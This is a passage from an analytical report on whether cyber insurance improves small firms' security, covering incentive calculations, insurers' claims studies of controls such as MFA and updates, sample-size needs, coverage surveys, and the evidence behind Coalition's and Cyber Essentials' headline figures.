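Suppose the practice lacks a control that costs $1,800 a year, and the insurer gives a $300 discount to firms that report having it. Each year the practice has a 2% chance of a claim, for which the insurer would pay $150,000. After a claim, the insurer checks with probability *a* whether the control was in place, and it pays nothing if the practice lied. A practice that lies therefore loses, on average, 0.02 × *a* × $150,000, or $3,000*a*, in payouts per year.

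The table gives the yearly cost of each choice, excluding the basic premium. In the right-hand column, the insurer refuses to cover a firm without the control and offers no discount.

| Choice | With a $300 discount | With refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Install the control | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Admit the gap | $0 | No cover |
| Lie | $3,000*a* − $300 | $3,000*a* |

With the discount, lying about the control is the practice's cheapest choice if the insurer checks fewer than 10% of claims. Above 10%, admitting that it lacks the control is cheapest. The practice never installs the control, however often the insurer checks, because admitting the gap costs $1,500 less.

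If the insurer refuses to cover firms without the control, the practice can no longer admit the gap and stay insured. Installing the control is then cheaper than lying if the insurer checks more than 60% of claims. That rate is high, given that in 2019 Panda and colleagues inferred that most insurers never checked.

The example leaves out the losses that the control is meant to prevent. If the control halves the chance of a claim to 1%, the insurer saves an average of $1,500 a year, five times the discount. The practice also saves money, because insurance doesn't cover all its losses. If payouts cover about 70% of the cost of an incident, as they did for small and medium-sized firms in the data that Pain and Romanosky cite, a $150,000 payout leaves the practice with about $64,000 in costs. Halving the chance of an incident therefore saves it about $640 a year on average.

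The control costs $1,800 and would save the insurer and the practice a combined $2,140 a year, so it is worth installing. But the practice would get only $940 of benefit, $640 from the control itself and $300 from the discount, so it still doesn't install it. A discount of $1,200 would be enough to change that, and the insurer would still be $300 better off.

The insurer may have good reasons not to offer that large a discount. It may not know that the control halves the risk, and a larger discount also makes lying more attractive. The insurer would have to check 40% of claims, up from 10%, to make admitting the gap better than lying. If it refuses cover instead, the practice's own savings reduce the checks needed to make installing the control better than lying from 60% of claims to about 39%.

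Attitudes to risk would change these thresholds too. Firms that dislike risk need less checking to stay honest, while a partner who thinks an attack will never happen needs more. The thresholds matter less if the insurer can confirm the control before the policy starts, because the insurer would then catch a lie immediately.

The most important omission is that the practice could find an insurer that doesn't require the control, or go without insurance. Pain and Romanosky report estimates that only around 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, and that 36% of those in Britain call its cost prohibitive. An extra $1,800 could persuade a firm that was already unsure about buying to go without. Refusal is a stronger incentive than a small discount only for firms that want cover badly enough to meet the conditions.

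### Refusals after the ransomware losses

Insurers became much stricter after ransomware caused heavy losses between 2019 and 2021. They raised premiums, set lower limits for particular kinds of loss, made some policyholders pay a share of each claim, and chose their customers more carefully. Minimum requirements became a normal part of the application.

The change is clearest for MFA. Romanosky and colleagues studied forms from 2007 to 2017, which asked about two-factor authentication, the most common kind of MFA, less often than about other technical measures. By 2022, Travelers considered a false answer about MFA serious enough to go to court over.

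Pain and Romanosky report that the insurer Allianz refused to cover a financial business because its network and devices were inadequately protected. Allianz also refused an airport that had no MFA for remote access, managed its backups poorly and did few checks on its suppliers. These examples show that such gaps can lead an insurer to refuse cover, but neither applicant resembles a 15-person practice, and two cases don't show how often insurers refuse.

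Pain and Romanosky also cite a 2024 survey by the security company Delinea, in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Delinea sells such products, and some of these companies would have bought them anyway. The survey is reasonable evidence that applicants commonly prepare for an insurer's requirements, but poor evidence of how much those requirements changed what companies bought.

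Cyber insurance prices have fallen since their peak. Pain and Romanosky give yearly growth rates for worldwide cyber premiums, both as paid and adjusted for price changes. From 2014 to 2022, premiums grew by 27% a year as paid but 7% after the adjustment, which implies that the price of the same cover roughly quadrupled. From 2022 to 2025, they grew by 7% a year as paid and 15% after the adjustment, so prices fell by about a fifth. Cover in 2025 still cost about three times as much as in 2014.

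In the United States, total premiums fell by 7% in 2024, from $9.84 billion to $9.14 billion, which NAIC describes as the first decline in the market's history. The number of policies barely changed. Claims rose by almost 40% to nearly 50,000, or a little over one claim per 100 policies. Many of these claims could have been small, so losses did not necessarily rise. NAIC also reports that the average ransom paid by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% that year.

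It is less clear whether cheaper insurance has brought looser requirements. Underwriters in the focus group by Nurse and colleagues said that competition limited what they could charge. Competition also gives insurers a reason to relax requirements, since a firm that one insurer refuses may find another that accepts it.

However, Marsh's clients reported near-universal use of MFA in 2025, so large firms do not appear to have dropped it as prices fell. This doesn't prove that insurers still insist on it, because a firm that has set up MFA has little reason to remove it. Data on controls that need continual work, such as testing backups, would be better evidence, since a firm could quietly stop that work. An insurer could also keep the requirement on its form but check the answers less carefully, and neither premiums nor the forms would reveal the change.

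## What claims data show about which security controls work

Loosening a requirement does no harm if the control it requires never prevented losses. Insurers should be able to tell whether it did, because they have a firm's answers about its security from before the policy began and its claims from afterwards.

### How a claims study works

An analyst records which policyholders in a large group had a certain control at the start of the year, then counts their claims during the year. The usual measure is claims frequency, the number of claims per 100 policies in a year. If firms without the control had 1.5 claims per 100 policies and firms with it had 1.0, the ratio of the two frequencies is 1.5.

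That ratio can be badly wrong if the two groups differ in other ways, especially in size. Coalition, an American company that sells cyber insurance together with security monitoring, had 1.21 claims per 100 policies in 2025 from businesses with revenue under $25 million. Businesses with revenue over $100 million had 5.72, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Large firms are also more likely to have security staff and the controls those staff install.

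In this made-up example, a control prevents 30% of claims in small and large firms alike.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Claims per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 5,000 firms, 35 claims | 5,000 firms, 175 claims | 2.1 |
| Without the control | 9,000 firms, 90 claims | 1,000 firms, 50 claims | 1.4 |

When firms of all sizes are pooled, those with the control have 50% more claims than those without it, so a useful control looks harmful. The analyst can correct this by comparing small firms with small firms and large with large, or by using a statistical model that adjusts for several characteristics at once. The analyst needs to account for industry in the same way. At-Bay, another American company that sells both cyber insurance and security services, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that manufacturers had about twice the claims frequency of professional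 services firms.

Neither method can adjust for factors that nobody recorded. If the accountancy practice's IT company installs updates quickly, it is probably careful about many other things too, and in a claims study the benefit of all that care would appear to come from the updates alone.

### A review of 18 studies

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, of how organisations' security related to what happened to them. Each study had to use data from real systems facing real attackers, which ruled out mathematical proofs and hypothetical networks. It had to examine security controls, procedures or technologies, not just the cost of incidents. It also had to measure an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation, which ruled out tests of whether an anti-virus program recognises a particular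 virus. Woods and Seymour excluded studies from before 2017 because attacks had changed so much.

The 18 studies measured how a total of 128 variables related to security outcomes. Woods and Seymour could not average the results because some studies counted insurance claims while others counted infected devices or hijacked email accounts. Instead, they looked for controls that ranked near the top in several studies.

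Woods and Seymour have both worked with Coalition, whose claims report is one of the 18 studies. Seymour is on the company's staff, and the two presented the results to American state insurance regulators (Seymour and Woods 2024, *Effectiveness of Security Controls*) in a session that the agenda lists as a presentation from Coalition. The article's disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest, though Woods and Seymour do discuss the danger of relying on companies' own research. They are somewhat reassured because the best-supported measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell.

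Reducing the number of ways into a firm's systems came first in their ranking, and installing updates promptly came second. The first includes hardening, which means replacing weak default settings and switching off unneeded services. The largest figure for hardening comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. Its analysts matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, they divided the probability of an incident among firms that answered no by the probability among firms that answered yes.

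| Control | Ratio | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on desktop computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of 7 days to fix high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of 7 days to fix critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |
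| Checking email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| MFA, yes to all three questions | 1.44 | not given |

The ratio of 5.58 for hardening is less impressive than it looks. It depends on the 4% of firms that answered no. The incident rate for all firms was 9.6%, which implies a rate of roughly 8% for firms that answered yes and 45% for those that answered no. A large organisation without any tool to enforce its settings probably lacks many other controls too. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately without adjusting for the others, so the ratio also includes the effect of those other gaps.

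The two figures for updates raise the same suspicion. Fixing critical flaws within a week should matter more than fixing high-severity ones that quickly, because critical flaws are more dangerous, yet the ratio for critical flaws is lower. Perhaps firms that aim to fix even the less dangerous flaws within a week are unusually careful.

The case for installing updates promptly is still good, because several other studies support it. Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running unsupported software, for which the maker no longer issues security updates, were 3.69 times as likely to make one. That was the largest effect of any variable tested, and Coalition (2023) reported that it held regardless of the organisation's size. In two studies that used scans from different companies, the speed of updates was the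 second-best predictor of claims or incidents. The mechanism is also obvious, since attackers break in through known flaws that updates would have closed.

In one study from the review, the size of web hosting companies, measured by the number of internet addresses and domains they managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. A firm can't do much about its size, so a variable that predicts claims well may be useless for advising firms how to prevent them.

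Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. For example, one study found that ransomware victims with backups paid the ransom as often as those without. But victims that were able to recover paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for the rest. An insurer that requires backups without asking for a test restore may therefore gain little from the requirement.

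The studies don't establish Woods and Seymour's further claim that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. Most compared firms that had chosen their controls, and none tested the effect of an insurer or government imposing one. Researchers have also studied internal controls less because outside scans can't detect most of them, and limited evidence for a control doesn't mean it fails. In a survey of Israeli firms, those with six easy controls, including updates, MFA and encryption, were much less likely to report an attack in the past year (42% against 80%). The survey relied on firms' own reports of their controls and attacks, but the result is some evidence for a short list of basic requirements.

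### Why MFA looks excellent in one study and weak in another

One study in the review found that MFA cut the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. But of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour compared, MFA had the weakest relationship with claims in Marsh McLennan's data.

The two studies' results differ partly because the Microsoft study counted hijacked accounts, while Marsh McLennan counted incidents of every kind. A ratio of 1.44 means that firms with broad MFA were about 31% less likely to have an incident. If 31 of every 100 incidents began with a stolen password, and the other 69 with an unpatched machine, a dishonest employee or a fake invoice, MFA that stops 99% of stolen-password logins would prevent about 31 of the 100, and both studies would be right. The true share of stolen-password incidents could be higher or lower, but it is certainly not 100%.

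Marsh McLennan's explanation is that many firms, like the accountancy practice, use MFA in only some places. If attackers chose among the practice's 17 accounts at random, MFA on 15 of them would prevent about 87% of takeovers. But if the other two accounts, which belong to the IT company and the AI agent, carried half the total risk, MFA would prevent just under 50%.

Gaps can't explain everything in the data, however. Marsh McLennan asked three questions about MFA, and the ratios were 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. A ratio below 1 means that firms with the control had more incidents. MFA for administrators is very unlikely to cause incidents, so either the figures are noisy or the firms that had it differed from the others to begin with. They may have been larger, or may have adopted MFA because criminals were already attacking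 them.

These differences between firms can also make MFA look more effective than it is. Another study in the review found that ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for victims without it. MFA doesn't restore encrypted files, so firms with MFA were probably better prepared in other ways.

The attackers may also have differed. According to Seymour and Woods, a study of Google accounts found that MFA stopped every automated attempt to take over an account, but text-message codes stopped only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Marsh's clients include large organisations that attract more determined criminals. NetDiligence (2026), a company that compiles cyber claims data, reports that attackers now routinely get around weak MFA, especially where text messages or old login methods remain available.

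For a 15-person practice, the account studies are probably the better guide to what MFA can do, since most attacks on the practice will be automated. However, Microsoft and Google were evaluating their own products and might not have published a disappointing result. Marsh McLennan's data better indicate how much an insurer learns when a firm says it uses MFA, which is much less than the account studies suggest, particularly now that nearly every applicant says so.

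### Newer evidence, from small firms and large ones

Marsh repeated its analysis in 2025, and hardening still ranked first. Endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that detects and responds to attacks on individual computers, came second. Marsh found that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. At that rate, a firm with EDR on all its computers would be about 27% less likely to have a breach than a firm with it on a quarter of them. MFA that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other MFA.

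Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to an incident were 13% less likely to have a serious one. This is surprising, because rehearsals cover what to do after a breach. Marsh thinks they lead firms to find and fix weaknesses, which is plausible, but careful firms may also be more likely to hold rehearsals. Marsh sells advice on cyber risk as well as arranging insurance, so it benefits when clients see more to improve. The practice is also unlikely to resemble the clients in this analysis. Their incident rate in the 2023 study was 9.6%, about eight times the claims frequency of Coalition's smallest customers, though it included incidents that led to no payment.

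Data from Coalition and the large insurer Chubb are more relevant to small firms. In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report*, American businesses with revenue under $100 million had 1.39 claims per 100 policies in 2025, compared with 5.22 for those with $100 million to $999 million and 9.95 for those with at least $1 billion. Even Chubb's smallest category includes firms with several hundred employees, so that category's rate may overstate the risk to a 15-person practice.

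Claims by small firms are rare but expensive. At-Bay's customers with revenue under $25 million lost an average of $180,000 per claim in 2025, up 26% in a year. Their ransomware claims became 21% more frequent and cost an average of $422,000. At-Bay attributes this partly to criminals who scan the internet for vulnerable equipment and attack whatever they find, and partly to small firms' lack of security tools and staff.

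#### Remote access

Much of that vulnerable equipment is for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to the office network from elsewhere. Attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims and through email in none. Coalition reported 59% for VPNs, counting only cases where investigators had confirmed the technology involved.

But Chubb lists phishing as the most common starting point for ransomware in 2025, ahead of remote access. The insurers have different customers and may classify the same attack differently. If a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password and uses it to log in to the VPN, one insurer could record phishing and another remote access. The label matters because the practice would need better staff training or MFA if the problem was phishing, and perhaps a new VPN if it was remote access.

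The riskiest brand of VPN also changes. In 2024, At-Bay's customers with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with no detectable VPN, according to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*. For other VPNs that firms ran on their own equipment, the figure was 3.7. In the second half of 2025, the criminal group Akira attacked users of SonicWall VPNs, which were the entry point for 55% of that year's remote-access ransomware claims. An insurer that had used the 2024 figures to raise prices for Cisco and Citrix users would have missed the risk from SonicWall.

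Insurers' own decisions also distort these comparisons. Seymour and Woods point out that once an insurer finds a product risky, it avoids firms that use the product or requires extra controls. The insured firms that still use the product are then safer than average, so the next year's data make it look less dangerous than it is.

#### Monitoring around the clock

At-Bay reports that 60% of Akira's victims had leading EDR software. The only victims who avoided full encryption of their systems also had managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which specialists watch the software's alerts around the clock. Two thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, when an unwatched alert would probably have waited until morning.

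At-Bay sells MDR, and its finding would hold even if MDR usually failed. For example, if Akira attacked 100 firms, 40 of them had MDR, and the only nine that avoided encryption were among those 40, then MDR failed to prevent encryption at the other 31. At-Bay also says that none of its own MDR customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but it does not say how many MDR customers it had or how many of them used SonicWall. Watching alerts at night is very likely to help, but these figures don't show how much.

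Chubb also has a service to promote, which scans its policyholders' systems and warns them about severe flaws. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of its claims that began with such a flaw fell from nearly 22% to about 9%, and Chubb links this drop to the warnings. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of claim increased, and Chubb gives no comparison with similar firms that received no warnings.

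#### Payment fraud

The most common losses have little to do with these controls. Fraudulent payments made up about 30% of At-Bay's claims in 2025, more than any other type. At Coalition, hijacked or misused business email and fraudulent transfers together made up 58% of claims. In one of Chubb's cases, a new employee changed a supplier's bank details after an email that seemed to come from the supplier, and the firm lost more than $100,000. A phone call to the supplier would probably have prevented the loss.

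At-Bay recommends confirming every change of payment details by voice or in person, but it does not report how many claims this prevents. None of the ten questions with the highest ratios in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study concerned payments. Claims data therefore provide the least evidence about payment checks, the kind of safeguard the practice most needs for an AI agent that prepares payments.

The evidence is better on what to do after a fraud. Of the victims who told At-Bay within three days, 70% got at least some money back, compared with 27% of those who waited more than 30 days. At-Bay benefits from prompt reports and advertises its recovery service, but it is clear enough why reporting early would help, because banks can freeze money only until the criminal moves it.

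### How many policies a study needs

Claims from small firms are so rare that an insurer needs a great many policies to measure the effect of one control. Suppose firms without a control have 1.0 claim per 100 policies a year and firms with it have 0.7. The insurer wants at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (the power). The number of policy-years it needs in each group is roughly

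*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly chances of a claim, 0.010 and 0.007. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.01685 / 0.000009, or about 14,700 policy-years in each group. The insurer would expect about 147 claims from the firms without the control and 103 from those with it, so its conclusion would depend on a difference of 44 claims.

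If half of an insurer's customers have a control, comparing them with the other half takes about 29,400 policy-years of data. An insurer with 5,000 small customers would need almost six years to collect that much, while attackers moved from one brand of VPN to another in about one year. Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, could collect it much faster, but even that may not be enough if nearly every firm gives the same answer about whether it has the control. If 95% have it, the comparison takes about 179,000 policy-years because so few firms lack it.

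Studying a single type of claim also needs more data. Coalition's customers had 0.32 ransomware claims per 100 policies in 2025. Detecting a 30% reduction in that rate would require about 46,000 policy-years in each group.

Large effects are much easier to detect. If unsupported software raised the claims frequency from 1.0 to 3.69, about 500 policy-years in each group would be enough to show it. This may be one reason insurers' reports so often feature controls and products that seem to change the risk by a factor of two or three. A control that prevents 30% of claims could be well worth buying even though most insurers couldn't prove that it works.

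Pooling data from several insurers is the obvious solution. Brokers already do this to some extent, because they place business with many insurers and can see claims from all of them. Woods and Seymour found that brokers such as Marsh and Gallagher Re had produced most of the insurance studies in their review. The others came from Coalition and At-Bay, both less than eight years old at the time, so an insurer doesn't need a long history to produce such a study. Seymour and Woods told regulators that traditional insurers don't run or share this kind of analysis.

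A useful pool of insurance data must include the controls of firms that made no claim, because claim rates can't be calculated without them, and the insurers must ask their questions in the same way. Analysts also need to account for firm size. In NetDiligence (2025), which combines claims from several insurers, large companies made up 2% of the data but more than half of all incident costs, so an analysis of total costs would mostly describe large companies.

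The formula also assumes that firms' claims are independent of each other. Akira alone accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and most of its victims used the same brand of equipment. A hundred claims from one campaign provide much less information than claims from a hundred separate attacks, so insurers need a larger sample than the formula suggests. They have far less data than this on AI agents.

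### Why insurers learn little from some incidents

A detailed investigation can partly make up for a small number of claims. If investigators establish that an attacker used an administrator account without MFA, the insurer learns something from a single case. But lawyers often limit what investigators write down.

After an attack, customers whose data leaked may sue the firm, and a written report listing its mistakes would be very useful to them. If a lawyer directs the investigation, attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, may protect it from disclosure to them. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that this promise of confidentiality helps explain why lawyers now have a dominant role in responding to attacks.

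Woods, Böhme and colleagues held 69 interviews with experts for *Lessons Lost* (2023). They found that lawyers directing an incident response often advised the technical specialists not to write down the steps needed to fix the problem or to produce a formal report. Lawyers also restricted access to documents that did exist, and added contractual and communication steps that slowed the response.

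Insurers lose information as a result. Seymour and Woods quote an underwriter from the research on privilege who complained that lawyers shared so little about investigations that insurers often had to rely on instinct. Another described how, after the losses of 2020, they rebuilt an insurer's approach to ransomware from personal understanding and "not from real data".

The lawyers give this advice because an attack can lead to a lawsuit. Of At-Bay's ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024, 6% eventually led to a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people that can last for years. The insurer often pays for the defence and any settlement, so it too may save money if no damaging report exists. Its interest in winning the lawsuit therefore conflicts with its interest in preventing future claims. The benefit of prevention is also spread over many firms, including other insurers' customers.

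Some insurers do learn how attackers got in. At-Bay, Coalition and Chubb all publish figures on this, and At-Bay and Coalition have their own response teams. A short record of the entry point may be enough for statistics, but the firm needs more detail to prevent a repeat. A large company may have security staff who took part in the investigation and remember what went wrong. In a 15-person practice, a partner may have learned about the attack only from a phone call with a specialist, and could easily forget the details before the next renewal.

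## Whether insured small firms became more secure

An insurer could influence only the firms that buy or apply for its cover, even if it knew exactly which controls work.

### Who has cyber insurance

The best figures come from Britain. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned the person most responsible for cyber security at 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, and asked half of them about insurance. Of that half, 47% had some cyber cover, mostly as part of a wider business policy. Only 10% had a policy specifically for cyber risks.

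| Size of business | Part of a wider policy | Specific cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (fewer than 10 staff) | 37% | 8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 40% | 15% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 36% | 24% |
| Large (250 or more) | 22% | 32% |

Another 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cover, which makes the totals uncertain. A 2025 survey by the research company GlobalData, reported by Life Insurance International, found that 26% of micro firms and 40% of small firms had cyber insurance, well below DSIT's figures of 45% and 55%. Some firms in the GlobalData survey may not have counted cover included in a wider policy.

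The two kinds of cover differ in how much the insurer can spend on assessing the customer. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) separates them, though it counts policies rather than firms and so can't show what share of American firms have cover. In 2024, add-ons to other policies made up 55% of cyber policies and brought in 4% of the premiums. Applied to the $7.08 billion that domestic insurers collected, those shares give an average of about $120 a year for an add-on and $2,500 for a primary policy, which is a cyber policy that pays first. An insurer can't do much underwriting for $120, so the accountancy practice might get an add-on by ticking a box when it renews its office insurance, without being asked about MFA.

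Firms also rarely claim on add-ons. NAIC's figures imply about 0.09 claims per 100 add-ons, compared with 1.7 per 100 primary policies. The add-ons may cover less, or firms may have forgotten they have them.

Long application forms and the threat of refusal therefore probably affect the 15% of small British firms with a specific cyber policy much more than the 40% with an add-on.

### Why small firms go without

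DSIT asked 267 businesses why they had no cyber insurance. The most common reason was that they had not heard of it (39%), followed by other budget priorities (34%) and a lack of interest among the firm's leaders (27%). Only 19% thought it too expensive.

Cost ranks higher in the UK government's *Insuring Resilience* (2025). Its survey went to 9,000 small and medium-sized firms in a database held by the accountancy company Grant Thornton. Only 104 replied, and 36 of those had no cyber insurance. Of the 36, 13 cited cost, 11 cited unclear or limited advice from brokers, and just 3 said they did not meet insurers' requirements. The 13 that cited cost may be the source of the 36% that Pain and Romanosky report for Britain.

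Most firms' experience of cyber attacks also gives them little reason to buy insurance. Among the businesses in DSIT's survey that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and only about one in 20 cost more than £4,000. With the practice's £5,000 deductible, an insurer would have paid nothing for at least 95% of these incidents. The case for insurance rests on rare large losses, which most owners have never had. Among At-Bay's smallest customers, for example, the average claim was $180,000.

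Actuarial Post's *Survey reveals most SMEs have experienced a cyber incident* describes a survey of small and medium-sized British firms by Coalition, which sells specific cyber policies. Of the firms that had decided against such a policy, 35% believed their wider business policy was sufficient. These firms may have enough cover, but they avoid most of the pressure that insurers put on applicants.

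### Firms that bought security to get cover

The weakest evidence that insurance improves security is what firms say about their motives. The Geneva Association (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of companies said they had increased their investment in security to apply for cover. As with Delinea's survey, some of these companies would have spent the money anyway. Spending is also a poor measure of what changed, because the money could have gone to tested backups or to a subscription that nobody uses.

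*Insuring Resilience* gives somewhat better evidence because it asked firms about insurers' requirements. Of its 68 insured firms, 65% (about 44) had to meet specific security requirements to get their policy, and half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 to comply. Some of these roughly 22 firms very probably would not have spent the money if insurers hadn't required it.

It is unclear how far this applies to a 15-person practice. About 1% of the firms that received the questionnaire completed it, and firms interested in the subject were presumably the most likely to respond. The median price of cover up to £1 million was £11,500, far more than the few hundred or few thousand dollars that many small American firms pay. The survey also didn't establish what security the firms had before they applied, or whether they kept it up.

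Respondents also had trouble with the security requirements. When asked to rank the drawbacks of cyber insurance, 29% put the difficulty of meeting those requirements first, while 21% put high premiums first. Some found it hard to judge whether their outsourced IT met the technical conditions, the same problem the partner at the practice faces. Only 48% said their insurer had offered any help.

### Help and warnings during the policy year

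Insurers could make up for a poor application process by helping customers afterwards. Many now include scans, advice and access to specialists in the price of a policy. Some buyers value the advice as well as the financial cover. A respondent at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that they had bought cover mainly because they were "just on [their] own" and wanted professional advice.

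Warnings about newly discovered weaknesses are the most promising of these services, because they arrive while the firm can still act and specify a single repair. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) reports more than 85,000 security alerts to policyholders in 2024 and more than 32,000 resolved issues, and presents the repairs as a direct result of the alerts.

If each alert concerned one issue, policyholders resolved about 38% of the issues. This figure overstates the effect of the warnings, because firms install many updates without any prompting from an insurer. The warnings led to about 6,500 repairs if firms would have fixed 30% of the issues anyway, and nearly 28,000 if they would have fixed only 5%. Coalition could narrow this range by comparing firms that had the same flaw and received the warning on different days, but its report contains no such comparison. The other 62%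 of issues were not resolved. A warning doesn't help a firm if it goes to a partner who doesn't understand it and doesn't forward it to the IT company.

Claims frequency hasn't fallen among Coalition's small customers. Businesses with revenue under $25 million averaged 1.08 claims per 100 policies from 2022 to 2024, and 1.21 in 2025. The warnings may still have helped, since attacks may have increased faster than defences improved. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) puts a business's chance of an incident at twice what it was five years earlier, and concludes that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer. Coalition uses this conclusion to promote its own combined insurance and monitoring, but it is hard to reconcile with surveys that treat spending as proof of better security.

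Help after an incident can reduce the loss without making the firm more secure. In one of Coalition's cases, a distributor of household goods wired $2.1 million to a fraudster who had forged an email from its landlord. The distributor reported the transfer soon afterwards, and within 24 hours all but about $100 had been frozen. Freezing the money did not make the distributor any better at spotting forged emails. Coalition also recovered the full amount in only 12% of the fraudulent transfers reported to it in 2024.

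### Does Coalition's approach mean fewer claims?

Coalition advertises a much larger effect. In its 2025 report, it said its policyholders' claims were 73% below the industry average. A year earlier it gave American regulators a figure of 64%, according to the minutes in NAIC (2024). If insurance with active monitoring really prevented nearly three quarters of claims, most doubts about insurers' influence would disappear.

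Coalition calculated the 73% figure by comparing its own claims frequency in 2023 with the average for specific cyber policies in figures that American insurers report to the NAIC. Coalition had about 1.6 claims per 100 policies that year, so the average must have been about 5.9.

One problem is that Coalition and the NAIC probably count claims differently. Coalition counts an incident as a claim only if it caused a loss. The NAIC includes claims that insurers closed without paying, which made up 74% of closed claims in 2024. If the same share applied in 2023 and only paid claims counted, the average of 5.9 would drop to about 1.5, slightly below Coalition's rate. This overcorrects, because Coalition also counts losses smaller than the deductible, for which it pays nothing. But the difference in definitions could still account for much of the 73%.

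Coalition's customers are also unusually small. In 2024, businesses with revenue under $25 million made 64% of its claims, at a rate of 1.07 per 100 policies. Those with revenue from $25 million to $100 million made 20%, at a rate of 3.99, and larger businesses made the rest, at a rate of 5.97. These figures imply that about 89% of Coalition's policies belonged to the smallest group. An insurer with the same rates in each group, but with 60% of its policies in the smallest group and 20% in each of the others, would have 2.6 claims per 100 policies. Coalition's rate of 1.48 would be 44% lower, even though its customers were no safer than the other insurer's customers of the same size. Size alone can't explain all of the 73% difference, since even Coalition's largest customers had only about six claims per 100 policies.

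The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. NAIC began separating primary from excess policies in its 2024 data. An excess policy pays only when a loss exceeds the limit of the policy beneath it. The table compares Coalition's 2024 US rate of 1.54 claims per 100 policies with three averages calculated from NAIC's figures.

| Comparison group | Claims per 100 policies | Coalition's rate |
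|---|---|---|
| Primary policies | 1.66 | 7% lower |
| Primary and excess policies | 2.29 | 33% lower |
| All cyber policies, including add-ons | 1.07 | 43% higher |

Excess policies raise the average because they had about ten claims per 100 policies, though fewer than 5% of those claims ended in a payment. Large companies probably report an incident to every insurer that might have to pay, so one attack can count several times. NAIC changed its categories between the two years, so the table doesn't repeat Coalition's calculation, and it doesn't correct for firm size or unpaid claims. It does show that an insurer can look better or worse than the market depending on which policies the market average includes.

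Finally, Coalition chooses its customers. Of the businesses it warned about critical problems when they asked for a quote in 2024, 614 neither fixed the problems nor bought the policy, and later suffered a ransomware attack. Coalition had more than 90,000 policyholders and 0.31 ransomware claims per 100 policies, or roughly 280 claims. Attacks on the 614 businesses therefore outnumbered those on its own customers by more than two to one. If these businesses had bought cover without fixing the problems, Coalition's claim rate would have been far higher.

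This is good evidence that Coalition can recognise a risky firm. It also means part of its low claims frequency comes from keeping such firms out, which doesn't make any firm more secure. Some applicants fixed their problems to get a policy, and those repairs are a real benefit, but the 73% figure doesn't isolate their effect.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain has tried another way to get small firms to adopt basic controls. The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014, after its security specialists had studied attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped each of them:

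- firewalls that admit only necessary connections from the internet
- secure settings on computers and other devices
- limits on who can use which accounts and data
- protection against malicious software
- prompt security updates

To get the basic certificate, a firm fills in an online assessment, which a board member signs and an outside body reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

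IASME runs Cyber Essentials for the government. According to its *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a British organisation with turnover under £20 million that certifies its whole operation is entitled to £25,000 of cover from the insurer AIG, including a 24-hour helpline. The firm adopts the controls first and can then opt into the insurance at no extra cost, whereas ordinarily a firm buys insurance and the insurer then asks for controls.

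#### The 92% figure

Supporters of Cyber Essentials often cite a figure from IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (September 2024), which reported 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the controls in place. In October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, used the figure in a speech published by the UK government, saying "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

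Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that the number comes from the provider of the free insurance. She wrote the piece for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. She compares certified organisations with "those without it" but does not give the number of claims or policies for either group.

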